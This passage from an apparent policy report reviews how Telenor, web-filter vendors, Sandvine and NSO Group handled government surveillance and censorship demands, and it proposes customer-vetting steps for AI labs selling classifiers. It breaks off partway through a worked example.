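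Telenor, which is majority-owned by the Norwegian state, did much more due diligence than the other three appear to have done. It began operating in Myanmar in 2014, after the military introduced limited democratic reforms, and had about 18 million customers by 2021. The Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025) gives the fullest account of what followed. National contact points are bodies that OECD governments set up to handle complaints under OECD standards for multinational companies. They can make findings and recommendations but cannot order compensation.

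Telenor had identified lawful interception as a serious risk from the start. It commissioned outside assessments, published the number of government requests and lobbied for better legal safeguards. Its manual required staff to refer unusual or dangerous requests to more senior people, up to the chief executive if necessary.

However, Telenor had not considered that full military rule might return, and it had no plan for leaving. The generals had never given up control, and their persecution of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in 2017 had shown what they were willing to do. In January 2021, a consultancy warned Telenor that official demands were becoming more severe and more frequent, and now included network shutdowns, blocking of independent media and real-time interception. The army seized power on 1 February, before Telenor could act on the warning.

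The number of requests for historical data had already been rising:

| Year | Requests | Share that Telenor met |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 | Not available |
| 2019 | 70 | 86% |
| 2020 | 97 | 94% |
| 2021 | 153 | 96% |

Telenor complied with every such request after the coup, which implies that its few refusals in 2021 came in January. One request could cover several people. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found that Telenor had handed over data on about 1,300 customers, nearly 500 of whom risked arrest as a result.

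Zeya Thaw, a rapper and former member of parliament, was one of the Telenor customers whose data went to Myanmar's military. According to SOMO's *Myanmar customers sue Telenor for sharing private data with military*, the military asked for his call records on 31 October 2021. Telenor's local subsidiary judged that disclosure would probably lead to his arrest, informed headquarters and handed over the records. Soldiers arrested him on 18 November, and the government hanged him the following July. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, supports the lawsuit over his death. The contact point did not investigate individual cases, but thought it probable that Telenor's data could have been "part of a puzzle" that helped the authorities identify people.

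Telenor bought, installed and tested interception equipment but says it never activated it, despite considerable pressure. This probably protected many customers for a time, though Telenor has said it would probably have turned the system on if the military had threatened its employees. It obeyed other orders, including some to block websites, social media and internet addresses (Hasselgård and Nordahl, 2026, *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne*).

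### How Telenor left

Telenor considered three ways to leave: returning its licence to the government, switching off the network or selling the business. It chose to sell to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million, and argued that this would keep customers connected and preserve an operator independent of the military. By November 2021 it was clear that the junta would insist on a local majority owner. The eventual partner, Shwe Byain Phyu, had close military ties, so the argument about independence no longer held. The sale went through in March 2022 and included the customer data and the interception equipment.

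Telenor checked the new partner's integrity, but the contact point found that Telenor should also have reassessed the danger to everyone affected. An assessment from November 2021 examined sudden abandonment and insolvency, neither of which happened, but not a sale. The contract did not require the buyer to adopt any human rights policy, and Telenor did not try to get such a clause, though it might have achieved little against a junta.

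Telenor says it could not delete the data. Its data centre was in an area under martial law, employees who erased records could have faced execution, and deletion would have taken long enough for the military to notice. These are strong reasons against deleting the data in 2021, but they do not explain why Telenor had no earlier plan. The contact point suggests that the company could have looked for ways to store less data before the coup.

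The hardest disagreement is about whether Telenor was right to put employees' safety before customers'. The contact point accepted that protecting employees was essential, but criticised Telenor for always putting them ahead of customers without weighing the risks in each case. It found no sign that Telenor had told at-risk customers how to protect themselves from misuse of their records. Telenor (2025) replied that no employer can give instructions that put employees' lives at direct risk, and that the contact point had left out confidential evidence. It also noted that international guidance did not formally call for exit planning before entry until 2022 or 2023.

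Telenor's position is persuasive when a soldier is demanding a file, because an engineer in Yangon should not have to risk execution over head office's failure to plan. But the company's rule was no reason to neglect measures that put no staff at risk, such as teaching customers about surveillance before the coup. The contact point did not decide whether the OECD's standards strictly required an exit plan at the time, but it concluded that one would have made a difference.

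### Remedy and prosecution in Norway

In 2022, Telenor and the complainants agreed to explore a fund for people in Myanmar whose digital records put them at risk. The complainants later asked Telenor for $180 million, or $10 per former customer, for uses including emergency grants and secure communications. Telenor wanted the fund only to raise awareness of digital risks, and the talks failed in 2024. By then, Telenor had paid for a study of the dangers. The contact point recommended that Telenor help create and finance the fund.

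The courts may require more. In April 2026, a Swedish non-profit filed a class action in Norway over at least 1,253 phone numbers, seeking €9,000 for each customer, or about €11 million in all. The claim rests on Norwegian law, so the US Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco* does not block it. On 15 September, Norwegian police searched Telenor's headquarters. B.T.'s *Norsk politi sigter Telenor i sag om data til Myanmars militærstyre* (2026) reports that police named the company a formal suspect for aiding crimes against humanity and breaching sanctions. This step comes before any indictment. The sanctions case is about surveillance equipment transferred in the sale without the foreign ministry's permission. Telenor says it had "no real choice" about the military's orders and is cooperating, according to The Straits Times' *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity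 in Myanmar* (2026).

Two days later, a district court allowed the class action to proceed, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*. Telenor has appealed, arguing that the case does not meet the conditions for a class action, Hasselgård and Nordahl reported on 18 October. A customer has also complained to the European body that supervises Norway's compliance with European market rules, arguing that the Norwegian authorities failed to protect his personal data during the sale, according to Digi.no's *Telenor-kunde fra Myanmar klager Norge inn for Esa* (2026). No court has yet ruled on whether Telenor is liable for anything that happened to its customers.

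### Applying the record to AI labs

Before an AI lab opens an office in a country, stores data there or agrees to run a ministry's classifier, it should ask what a worse government could do with the same product. An elected government might order a moderation system to detect incitement to violence, and a junta could inherit the system, its settings and its records overnight. Telenor's assessments covered interception in detail but missed this larger risk, so the assessor should consider a coup or a disputed election even when the current customer seems reasonable.

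Labs also need to plan for the risk of lawful orders. They can read a country's emergency and data laws before signing, decide which orders they would refuse, and choose who will make the decision. A lab that complies with an order can apply it as narrowly as possible and tell users about it where that is safe, as Mobinil did when it told users the source of its messages.

How much the lab can see depends on where the classifier runs. Installing it on a ministry's own servers resembles direct access, because the ministry can change the policy and search the results without telling the lab. A hosted service is more like a system of individual requests, since the lab can notice if a policy on threats is changed to target posts about the president. But hosting may also leave the lab with flagged posts and account numbers that a government can demand. The lab should therefore keep as little of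 this data as it can and delete it routinely, because deleting it after a government demands it would be an act of defiance.

A lab's plan for leaving a country has to cover its tools as well as its data. A lab can withdraw a fine-tuned model when it ends the service if it keeps the model on its own servers abroad. But if it sells a local subsidiary with the model and logs included, the buyer gets both, and so does any partner the government later imposes on the buyer. The OECD also expects companies to consider the harm that leaving may do.

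The comparison between phone operators and AI labs has limits, mostly because an operator has masts it cannot move, local staff whom the police can arrest and a licence that the government can cancel. A lab may serve the same country from abroad with none of these, and then the worst the government can usually do is block the service or stop paying. Such a lab can rarely use Telenor's strongest defence, that refusal would have put its employees' lives at risk. The lab loses much of its protection from government pressure if it opens an office, rents a local data centre or relies on a reseller whose staff live in the country.

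A lab's withdrawal may also do less damage than a telecom company's. Telenor's customers needed its network to reach hospitals, banks and one another, including through encrypted apps. The public would lose nothing comparable if a lab declined to build a ministry's censorship classifier. But if a lab withdrew a general chatbot, people who use it to get around state media could lose a valuable source of information.

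Telenor's staff in Myanmar understood what the military would probably do with Zeya Thaw's call records, but an engineer in California who receives a list of forbidden phrases in Burmese may not recognise the name of a protest movement. A lab without staff in the country therefore needs advice from people who know the country's politics before it accepts such an order.

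## What happened when filtering and surveillance vendors adopted human rights policies?

A company that sells filtering software from abroad can refuse a repressive government more easily than Telenor could. Some vendors promised in writing to do so, others set up ethics committees, and one published no such promise and sued its critics.

### Filters for schools and offices

Web filters are the closest precedent for safety classifiers. Schools and offices buy them to keep pornography, gambling and viruses off their networks. The vendor sorts websites into categories, and the customer chooses which to block. *Planet Netsweeper* (Dalek, Gill and colleagues, 2018), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, lists the categories of one Canadian vendor, Netsweeper, which include "Viruses" and "Gambling" but also "Political", "Religion" and "General News". An internet provider that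 serves a whole country can choose from the same list and add addresses of its own, such as those of opposition newspapers. The vendor's categories then help to determine what people can read. An AI lab that sells a classifier with ready-made categories is in a similar position.

Websense, an American filtering company, had a policy against selling to governments or internet providers engaged in government-imposed censorship, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Websense Bars Yemen's Government from Further Software Updates*. If it discovered such censorship after winning a contract, it would withdraw its technology. The policy made exceptions for government programmes that kept pornography from minors or blocked child pornography. An AI lab could write a similar rule for classifiers, since the exceptions depend on what the customer blocks.

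In August 2009, the OpenNet Initiative, a research project that documented internet filtering, reported that two Yemeni providers were using Websense for government censorship. They had blocked independent news sites and, at least during the 2006 elections, opposition sites, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Websense yanks censorware from Yemen* (2009). YemenNet, the larger of the two, had bought a licence for too few users, which made its blocking haphazard. Websense investigated and stopped sending updates to both providers. The Register (2009) said the filter would still run but become less reliable as the content the censors wanted to block changed.

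Websense gave up a customer to keep its promise, but only after outsiders had found the violation. This did little for Yemenis, because YemenNet was using Netsweeper by 2011. The Houthis, an armed group, later took control of YemenNet, and Citizen Lab (2015) found it blocking a wide range of political content and every address in Israel's .il domain. People who tried to open a blocked news site saw a fake network error, so they could not tell that the site was censored.

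Pakistan also found another supplier. When its government asked for proposals for a national filtering and blocking system, Websense responded with a public statement, *Say NO to Government Censorship of the Internet in Pakistan*. Websense had joined the GNI in December 2011, but its commitments did not bind its competitors. In June 2013, Citizen Lab researchers documented Netsweeper on the network of Pakistan's largest provider, where it blocked independent media and sites about human rights.

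### Counting Netsweeper's installations

Netsweeper, by contrast, claimed that customers could use its product to meet government rules "based on social, religious or political ideals" (quoted in OpenNet Initiative, 2011).

Dalek and colleagues counted Netsweeper's installations without the company's help. They first searched Shodan and Censys, two public databases of devices connected to the internet, for signs of its software, such as the titles of its administration pages. They added records from volunteers who run censorship tests in many countries. Another product might share a single sign, so they probed each address and accepted it only if it showed a distinctive sign, such as the text ".netsw" in the device's system description, or several weaker ones. They then tested which sites the confirmed filters blocked.

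The researchers found Netsweeper installations in 30 countries. The true number is probably higher, because the method detects only devices visible from the public internet. They then focused on ten countries where the filters served the general public and where human rights or a history of censorship were a concern: Afghanistan, Bahrain, India, Kuwait, Pakistan, Qatar, Somalia, Sudan, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. The filters blocked religious content in Bahrain, political campaigns in the Emirates and news sites in Yemen. Netsweeper had also created a category called "Alternative Lifestyles", which seemed mainly meant to block LGBTQ sites that contained no pornography, including those of HIV prevention groups.

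Netsweeper did not answer Citizen Lab's letters about the earlier reports. In January 2016, it sued the group's director and the university for defamation, seeking $3.5 million, and dropped the case in April. Before the 2018 report, it responded that it "cannot prevent an end-user from manually overriding its software". This may be a fair defence when a censor enters a newspaper's address by hand, but it does not explain a category that Netsweeper designed. In Bahrain, a public tender indicated that the company had won a bid to supply a "national website filtering solution", so it almost certainly knew the purpose.

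### Blue Coat and its distributor

Sometimes a vendor does not know who the buyer is. Blue Coat Systems, a Californian company, made devices that monitor and control web traffic. In 2011, activists disclosed that the Syrian government was using them to block websites and watch dissidents during its crackdown. The company said someone had "unlawfully diverted" the equipment without its knowledge, according to Bloomberg's *Francisco Partners* (2021).

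Computerlinks FZCO, Blue Coat's authorised distributor in Dubai, sold $1.4 million worth of Blue Coat devices to the state body that controls Syria's internet access, in three transactions between October 2010 and May 2011. It had told Blue Coat that the devices were going to Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dubai firm fined $2.8 million for shipping Blue Coat monitoring gear*. Computerlinks also helped the Syrian body use the devices to monitor individuals' browsing, as Privacy International's *US government cracks down on surveillance technology reseller* reports, so the distributor knew what they were for.

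The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, found another middleman. Its officials said that Waseem Jawad, trading as Infotec, had ordered several of the devices from an authorised distributor in December 2010. In April 2013, Computerlinks agreed to pay $2.8 million, the legal maximum, and to submit to independent audits (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2013). The penalty was twice the value of the sales.

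The case rested on the US embargo against Syria, not on the Syrian government's treatment of dissidents. The same sale to a repressive country under no embargo might well have been legal. EFF concluded that a vendor has to identify the ultimate purchaser, however many middlemen are involved. Blue Coat's own distributor had given it false information about the purchaser, so Blue Coat would have had to confirm the order with the supposed customers in Iraq and Afghanistan.

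### Sandvine's first ethics committee

Sandvine, founded in Canada, makes deep packet inspection equipment, which examines internet traffic and can manage, block or monitor it. Phone companies use it to stop spam and relieve congestion. Its co-founder Don Bowman told Bloomberg that the company used to turn down some customers, including a partly state-owned Turkish operator that wanted help spying on emails. Francisco Partners, an American private equity firm, bought Sandvine in 2017, replaced all its executives and merged it with Procera, a competitor whose staff had already objected to sales to Egypt and Turkey.

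The new management pursued government contracts. From 2018 to 2020, Sandvine agreed to deals worth more than $100 million with governments in at least 15 countries, including Belarus, Egypt, Eritrea and Uzbekistan. Freedom House, a group that rates political freedom, classed all 15 as partly free or not free. In an internal newsletter, Sandvine's chief technical officer suggested that the company could appeal to governments whose surveillance had been hindered by encryption, because its equipment could "show who's talking to who, for how long".

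Sandvine had a Business Ethics Committee for much of this period. Sandvine said publicly that the committee considered a customer's human rights record, its country's commitment to free access to the internet, and any sanctions. But six current and former employees told Bloomberg that the committee rarely vetoed a sale. In early 2018, executives also removed "traffic blocking", the company's term for internet censorship, from the ethics review. The committee could then approve a sale to a government without asking whether it would use the equipment to block news, the most likely abuse.

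Researchers outside the company were finding evidence of misuse. A device that inspects traffic can also alter it, for example by answering a request for an ordinary website with an instruction to download spyware. Citizen Lab's *Sandvine* describes how the group found devices apparently doing this to people in Turkey, Syria and Egypt in 2018. The company dismissed some of the findings as technically inaccurate. In September 2023, Citizen Lab (2023) wrote to the company about another attack that used the same method on a person in Egypt. The researchers traced the attack to a link between two Egyptian phone networks and attributed it to Sandvine's PacketLogic devices because of how the attacking equipment behaved.

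Sandvine responded differently in Belarus, where the government used its equipment in August 2020 to help shut down news sites, social media and messaging apps during protests over a disputed election. The chief technical officer at first told worried employees that Sandvine did not want to play "world police". After Bloomberg revealed the deal, a US senator called for an investigation into possible sanctions violations and Sandvine cancelled the contract, according to CyberScoop's *Networking firm Sandvine cancels Belarus contract, citing ‘custom code’ that aided censorship*. Sandvine said someone had inserted custom code into its products to obstruct the flow of information, and that this automatically ended the licence.

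Belarus refused to return the equipment, which remained in two data centres in Minsk and continued to filter a large share of the country's international traffic. A co-founder of a Belarusian human rights group told Bloomberg that "the damage has already been done".

### Blacklisting, withdrawal and insolvency

On 27 February 2024, the US government added Sandvine's offices in six countries to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions of Entities, Revisions of Entries, and Removal of an Entity* (2024) gave only one reason, which was that Egypt used the company's technology for mass web monitoring and censorship, to block news and target political actors and human rights activists. Sandvine could still sell to anyone, but its American suppliers now needed licences to sell to it, which officials would normally refuse. Bloomberg's *Sandvine to Exit Dozens of Countries,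 Replace CEO in Revamp* (2024) reported that the company could no longer obtain crucial components and struggled to win new customers.

Sandvine hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to identify reforms and to lobby officials. By August, Sandvine's lenders had taken over the company from Francisco Partners. They cut its debt and agreed in September to put in new money, as Sandvine's *New ownership group commits new financing* (2024) announced. On the same day, the company promised to leave every non-democratic country. It had already left 32 countries and would leave another 24, by 31 March 2025 for the Egyptian government and by 31 December 2025 for everyone else. In a statement that its successor, AppLogic Networks, still publishes, Sandvine acknowledged that governments had misused its products and that its earlier responses had been insufficient.

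The US government removed Sandvine from the Entity List on 21 October 2024. In *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security gave a "newly created" Business Ethics Committee as one of the reasons, although Sandvine had had a committee of that name for years. Access Now welcomed the reforms in *Proceed with caution* (2024) but objected that officials had acted on promises, eight months after the listing and about one month after the company's press release. It wanted a probation period with regular public reports, and the threat of relisting if Sandvine did not keep its promises.

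The company's finances did not recover after the delisting. According to Insolvency Insider Canada, about 45% of its 2023 revenue had come from countries it had left or was leaving. On 7 November, it filed for creditor protection in Canada, owing $431.8 million in secured debt (McIntyre, 2024, *Sandvine files for bankruptcy protection after U.S. blacklist sinks revenue*). Sandvine (2024) disclosed that more than 97% of its secured lenders had agreed to the restructuring on 2 October, before the delisting. An Ontario court approved the plan in January 2025, and the business re-emerged on 3 March as AppLogic Networks, with a new chief executive and board.

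### What can outsiders check at AppLogic Networks?

In a letter to Access Now, AppLogic Networks (2026) lists 24 measures. The broadest is a rule against doing business with governments or anyone else in countries that independent indices class as authoritarian. It names two, the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index and Freedom House's internet freedom report. An ethics officer reports to the chief executive, and a human rights adviser reports to the board. The ethics committee now includes technical staff who can explain what a product can do. The company also reviews some sales in advance and says it has declined some as a result.

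Using an index makes the rule easy to apply and harder for a salesperson to dispute, but it gives each country a single rating. Dalek and colleagues included India among their ten countries because of its long history of internet filtering, even though the Democracy Index did not rank it as authoritarian. Access Now made the same criticism of Sandvine's plan, arguing that a democracy can misuse the technology too.

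Three of the measures are technical. AppLogic's products hide subscribers' identities unless the customer buys a specific licence to see them. Customers also need separate licences for blocking and for redirecting traffic. Where possible, the products mark redirected traffic to show that an AppLogic product redirected it and who operates that product. By licensing blocking and redirection separately, AppLogic Networks accepts that they carry a greater risk than its products' other functions, although it argues elsewhere, correctly, that both are standard in thousands of networking products. An AI lab could do the same with a classifier, providing verdicts on text for free but requiring approval before a customer can link them to user accounts.

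Of these measures, outsiders can best test the marks on redirected traffic, because researchers such as Citizen Lab already identify equipment by its behaviour. Outsiders can also confirm appointments and published policies. They cannot check the sales that AppLogic says it declined, because it gives no names or numbers. AppLogic has also promised to give 1% of annual profits, or at least $25,000, to groups that defend human rights and internet freedom, but it does not name the organisation that received the first donation.

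Membership in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) adds some outside scrutiny. GNI announced AppLogic Networks' observer status on 17 November 2025 (*GNI Welcomes New Observer Member*, 2025). Observers spend a year learning how GNI's framework operates. AppLogic still called itself an observer on 20 February 2026, but its list of press releases records full membership in 2026, apparently after 3 March.

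AppLogic's promise is hardest to verify in Egypt. The company announced in January 2026 that it had met its deadlines. In February, Access Now and ten other organisations asked for documentary proof, an account of any equipment left behind and a plan for remedy. Access Now's *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* reports that at least 630 websites are blocked in Egypt. Its main recent example is the news outlet Zawia3, which it says was blocked in February 2025. This is weak evidence against AppLogic because the block came before the company's deadline for government customers. Egypt could also be using another supplier's equipment by now.

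AppLogic replied that neither it nor Sandvine does business in Egypt or owns any hardware there, but it did not say whether any of the old equipment still works. A government that has bought a device owns it and may be able to keep using it, as Belarus did. The two sides also blame each other for the failure to hold meetings with Egyptian groups. Nobody has shown that people harmed by the equipment have received any remedy, and Access Now's *Joint letter to Sandvine on announced reforms* had already raised the lack of remedy in 2024.

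### NSO Group

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone. Francisco Partners owned most of it from 2014 to 2019. A senior employee told Bloomberg that the firm's representatives helped approve every deal. According to a former employee, they often learned about abuses from the press and would suspend customers temporarily but were reluctant to cut them off permanently.

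In September 2019, under new owners, NSO announced a human rights policy based on the UN Guiding Principles. The company promised to assess customers before a sale, to restrict them by contract to fighting serious crime and terrorism, and to investigate reports of misuse. In 2021, NSO said it had turned down more than $300 million of business on human rights grounds and had disconnected five customers since 2016. Francisco Partners has similarly said that ethics committees at its companies blocked more than $100 million in lawful sales. Outsiders cannot tell from these totals whether the companies refused the right customers, and NSO did not name the ones it kept.

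Abuses continued under the policy. In July and August 2020, Pegasus operators hacked the phones of 36 people who worked for Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. From mid-2020 to late 2021, Pegasus operators also hacked the phones of at least 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador. The US government put NSO on the Entity List in November 2021, where it remained four years later.

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 of its users. A California jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in May 2025. The judge later reduced the award to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. American investors took control of NSO that autumn. In January 2026, NSO promised accountability in a new transparency report but gave no figures for customers it had refused, suspended or dropped. Unlike Sandvine, it has not promised to sell only to democracies.

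### Sanctions, lenders, journalists or policies?

| Company | Policy | Who checked it | What triggered change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websense | No sales for government censorship, with narrow exceptions | OpenNet Initiative | Researchers' findings in Yemen | Updates stopped; YemenNet moved to Netsweeper |
| Netsweeper | Little or nothing published by 2018 | Citizen Lab | No comparable change by 2018 | Filters in 30 countries |
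| Blue Coat | Relied on its distributor's word about the buyer | US export officials | Embargo investigation | Distributor fined and audited |
| Sandvine, to 2023 | Ethics committee, with censorship outside its review from 2018 | Journalists and Citizen Lab | Press reports on Belarus | One contract cancelled; equipment stayed |
| Sandvine and AppLogic, from 2024 | Sales only in democracies | US officials; GNI from late 2025 | Entity List | 56 countries left, by the company's count; insolvency |
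| NSO Group | 2019 policy based on the UN Guiding Principles | NSO itself; outside researchers; a US court | Lawsuit and Entity List | Court order protecting WhatsApp; no general withdrawal |

Websense and Netsweeper can be compared unusually directly because researchers caught both supplying the same Yemeni internet provider. Websense, which had a policy, cut the provider off, while Netsweeper sued over the findings. The policy probably helped, since Websense would have broken a public promise by continuing to supply the provider. But managers who dislike censorship are also more likely to write such a policy, and two companies are too few to separate the policy's effect from that of the managers' attitudes.

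For Sandvine, the evidence points much more strongly to sanctions. After researchers published findings in 2018 and journalists exposed its contracts in 2020, the company withdrew from one country. Within seven months of being added to the US Entity List, it promised to leave 56. US officials credit the listing, which is in their interest, but so does John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, who told Bloomberg that the American approach "packs a punch". *Sandvine Removed from Commerce Department's Entity List*, by the company's law firm Paul, Weiss, states that Sandvine hired the firm in response to the listing. The loss of nearly half its revenue also suggests that the withdrawal was real and included countries where it had customers.

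Journalists and researchers still made the listing possible. A government would have learned very little from Sandvine's ethics committee alone. Access Now says that it and other groups gave US policymakers evidence of abuse and urged them to act.

The lenders' influence is harder to isolate. They replaced the board and paid for the new strategy, so without them the promises might have failed for lack of money. But they took over after the blacklist had begun cutting off the company's supplies, and leaving Egypt was part of what the company had to do to get off the list. No published evidence shows whether the lenders would have given up 45% of revenue if the US government had not been involved.

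NSO's record shows that blacklisting does not always have this effect. One plausible reason is that Sandvine could survive without its repressive customers by selling to phone companies in democracies, and it needed American parts to serve them. NSO sells only to governments, which value its product because it breaks into phones. An AI lab is more like Sandvine, since censorship ministries would be a small part of its market. However, the US government could put a lab in France or China on the Entity List, but not one in California.

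## How should a lab assess a customer before a sale?

Sandvine's ethics committee rarely vetoed a sale, and a distributor gave Blue Coat false information about the buyer. To avoid both failures, a lab has to refer every risky order to someone who can stop it, and check what buyers and middlemen say against sources they do not control. Published advice from the OECD, the US State Department and BSR covers most of this procedure.

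### The US guidance on surveillance sales

On 30 September 2020, the State Department published guidance for American companies that sell products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments, or to private buyers close to those governments. It applies the UN Guiding Principles to individual sales. The guidance is voluntary (US State Department, 2020) and creates no obligations under US law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes it as most helpful when the exporter needs no licence, as is usually the case for a lab selling safety tools.

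The guidance covers any product that a customer can use to monitor people or collect identifying information about them, even if the supplier never intended this. That includes classifiers that sort people's posts, but it doesn't include refusal training, so a lab has to extend the method to cover censorship.

Much of the guidance consists of "red flags", facts that call for more checks. Examples are reports that someone has misused a similar product, a buyer with close ties to the security services, and vague laws on government access to data. A company does not have to cancel a sale because of a red flag, but the department wanted companies to weigh each one alongside the others and the circumstances of the order.

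ITIF (2019), an American technology policy think tank, objected to an earlier draft, arguing that many companies cannot properly judge whether a foreign agency will misuse a product, and asked the department to give them more help. This is a fair point about a start-up where no one reads the customer's language. Such a start-up has good reason to hire outside experts or decline the order, but not to approve it unexamined.

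American companies now have less official help than ITIF was asking for. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation that eliminates several human rights offices, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2025). Humanity United's *U.S. Department of State Reorganization Harms U.S. Efforts to Advance Peace* argues that staff cuts at the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor, where the draft originated, have made the bureau's work, including promoting rights in business, virtually impossible to continue. The US State Department's *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), which warned that people can misuse AI for mass surveillance and censorship, is now on an archive site. It is unclear whether the department still supports the 2020 guidance.

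A lab can still use the guidance, since it never had legal force, but should be careful with one source it recommends, the State Department's annual reports on human rights in each country. According to the public broadcaster WHRO (2025), a spokesperson said officials had rewritten those reports to make them easier to read and closer to President Trump's priorities. Amnesty International USA's *Rights Groups Raise Alarm Over Reports of State Department’s Restriction* (2026) adds that the department has reportedly told staff not to draw on organisations that promote racial justice or transgender rights. A reviewer should compare the newest report with older editions and with other organisations' findings.

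### Six steps

The OECD recommends an escalation system that flags high-risk sales without burdening the rest, and suggests attaching it to the export control and sanctions checks a company already runs. A lab could do this in six steps:

1. Screen every order. A short form records who is buying, who will operate the tool, what policy it will enforce, in which country, and whether it will receive account names or numbers.
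2. Escalate the risky ones. Some answers send the order to a trained reviewer automatically: a government or state-owned buyer, an unnamed end user, categories that mention politics or religion, records tied to accounts, or installation on the customer's own servers. The salesperson cannot waive this.
3. Investigate. The reviewer answers the questions in the table below and notes where each answer came from.
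4. Consult people who know the country and the customer, including those the tool could harm.
5. Decide whether to approve, approve with conditions or refuse. If an important question has no answer, the order waits.
6. Record the evidence, the reasons, the conditions and the events that would reopen the case.

The review should begin before the lab builds a demonstration, because a team that has spent three months on a pilot will find reasons to continue. The lab should also repeat the review after approving a customer. The State Department advised companies to check again before renewing a licence, before providing new services and after political changes in the customer's country.

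### What to ask, and how a customer could mislead

| | Question | Evidence | How a customer could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Who writes the policy? | The full text, sample posts, and a list of who can edit it | Submit a mild policy and replace it after delivery |
| | Does the tool identify authors? | The data fields the customer will send | Call account numbers "ticket numbers" and match them later |
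| | Are logs kept? | Storage settings, location and search rights | Switch off the tool's logs but copy its results elsewhere |
| Customer | Who owns and controls it? | Company registers, accounts, public tenders | Buy through a shell company |
| | What links does it have to the police or intelligence services? | Budgets, legal powers, managers' careers | Order through a civilian department |
| | What is its record? | Court files, press reports, technical research | Offer references from friendly agencies |
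| Place | What speech does the law punish? | Statutes and recent prosecutions | Cite the constitution and omit the insult law |
| | Can courts stop the government? | Rulings against it, and whether it obeyed | Describe an appeal that nobody has ever won |
| | What happens to critics? | Local journalists, lawyers and prisoner lists | Present the silence of frightened people as consent |
| Route | Who is the end user? | A signed statement, then direct contact | Name a harmless organisation |
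| | Can anyone pass the tool on? | Reseller and sublicence contracts | Transfer it to a sister agency |
| | Who can see and stop the use? | The hosting arrangement | Start on a hosted service, then ask for a local copy |

The State Department suggested asking whether a product can derive sensitive insights about identifiable people without modification, and whether it is unique or available from other suppliers. BSR's *Human Rights Assessment of the Software-as-a-Service Sector* adds that the risk can depend on how much the customer can customise a service and whether it runs in the cloud or on the customer's premises. Customisation creates risk, but it also gives the reviewer the best evidence, because the customer has to describe what it wants. The lab can ask for 200 sample posts, labelled as the customer would label them, and have an independent speaker of the language read them. This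 may reveal that a policy against "extremism" that looked acceptable also covers complaints about a minister.

The lab should also review its own marketing. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that the EU's guidelines for exporters treat the way a product is marketed as a possible red flag. For example, a salesperson who advertises a classifier as a way to "find agitators" is stating its intended use.

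Know-your-customer checks verify a customer's identity, ownership and purpose before and during supply. Banks use them against money laundering, and exporters use them to keep goods from forbidden buyers. The State Department's 2019 draft referred companies to the Commerce Department's version of these checks, according to ArentFox Schiff's *US State Department Seeks Feedback on Amorphous Human Rights Due Diligence*.

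A lab has to check who controls a customer as well as what percentage each owner holds. Suppose an interior ministry owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the firm placing the order. The ministry's share of the firm is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so a search for majority owners could miss it. But the ministry still controls the firm, because it can outvote the holding company's other shareholders and so decide how the holding company votes its majority stake in the firm.

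These checks identify a customer but don't show much about how it treats people. An interior ministry has a genuine address, a bank account and no hidden owner, so it would pass most identity checks. BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Products and Services* (2021) therefore adds questions about the end user's incentives, its actual practices, and whether it intends to modify the product.

The State Department's list of warning signs about a country includes laws that the public cannot read, rules that force companies to store data inside the country, and state ownership of internet providers. A reviewer should give recent prosecutions more weight than the wording of the statutes, because many countries keep old insult laws they never use. The findings also go out of date quickly. Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026) records the twentieth consecutive year of decline in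 global freedom, so a lab signing a five-year contract should not assume that conditions in the country will stay the same.

Orders that come through other companies are the hardest to check. BSR's *Developing Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Technology Sales* draws on interviews with sales and compliance managers at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, another technology vendor and several of their resellers. It describes long chains of companies between vendor and end customer, heavy pressure to sell, and compliance teams with little expertise in human rights. A lab can train its resellers and give them a way to report worrying orders, as the OECD suggests. The lab should still contact the end user itself, using a telephone number or address that the reseller did not supply.

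### One classifier, three customers

Suppose a lab offers a hosted classifier that applies any written policy. It receives three orders from a country that punishes insults to the president and jailed several bloggers last year.

**A newspaper wants to moderate its comments.** Private shareholders own it, its editors have criticised the government, and its policy covers threats, spam and personal abuse. The samples match the policy. The main danger is that the police could demand records showing who wrote a flagged comment.

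The lab should approve the order on three conditions: the newspaper sends comments without names or account numbers, the lab deletes the text after it returns a verdict, and an editor reviews removed comments when readers complain. The lab should reopen the case if the newspaper changes owners or asks for a political category.

The communications ministry wants custom categories, including child abuse material, incitement to violence and "insults to national dignity", and it wants every verdict stored beside the author's account number. The samples for the third category include jokes about the president. Prosecutors used posts collected by the same ministry against two of the jailed bloggers.

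The lab should refuse. A promise not to misuse the classifier would be worthless, because the ministry's stated use is to find and record these people. The lab could consider a new order limited to child abuse material and incitement. Under that order, the ministry could not edit the definitions or receive account numbers, the classifier would be hosted abroad, and an independent body would review the results. If the ministry insists on the account numbers, the lab will know that it mainly wanted to identify people.

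A reseller wants access for a client it describes only as "a large public institution" that needs to moderate a discussion forum. The client could be a university or a secret police agency.

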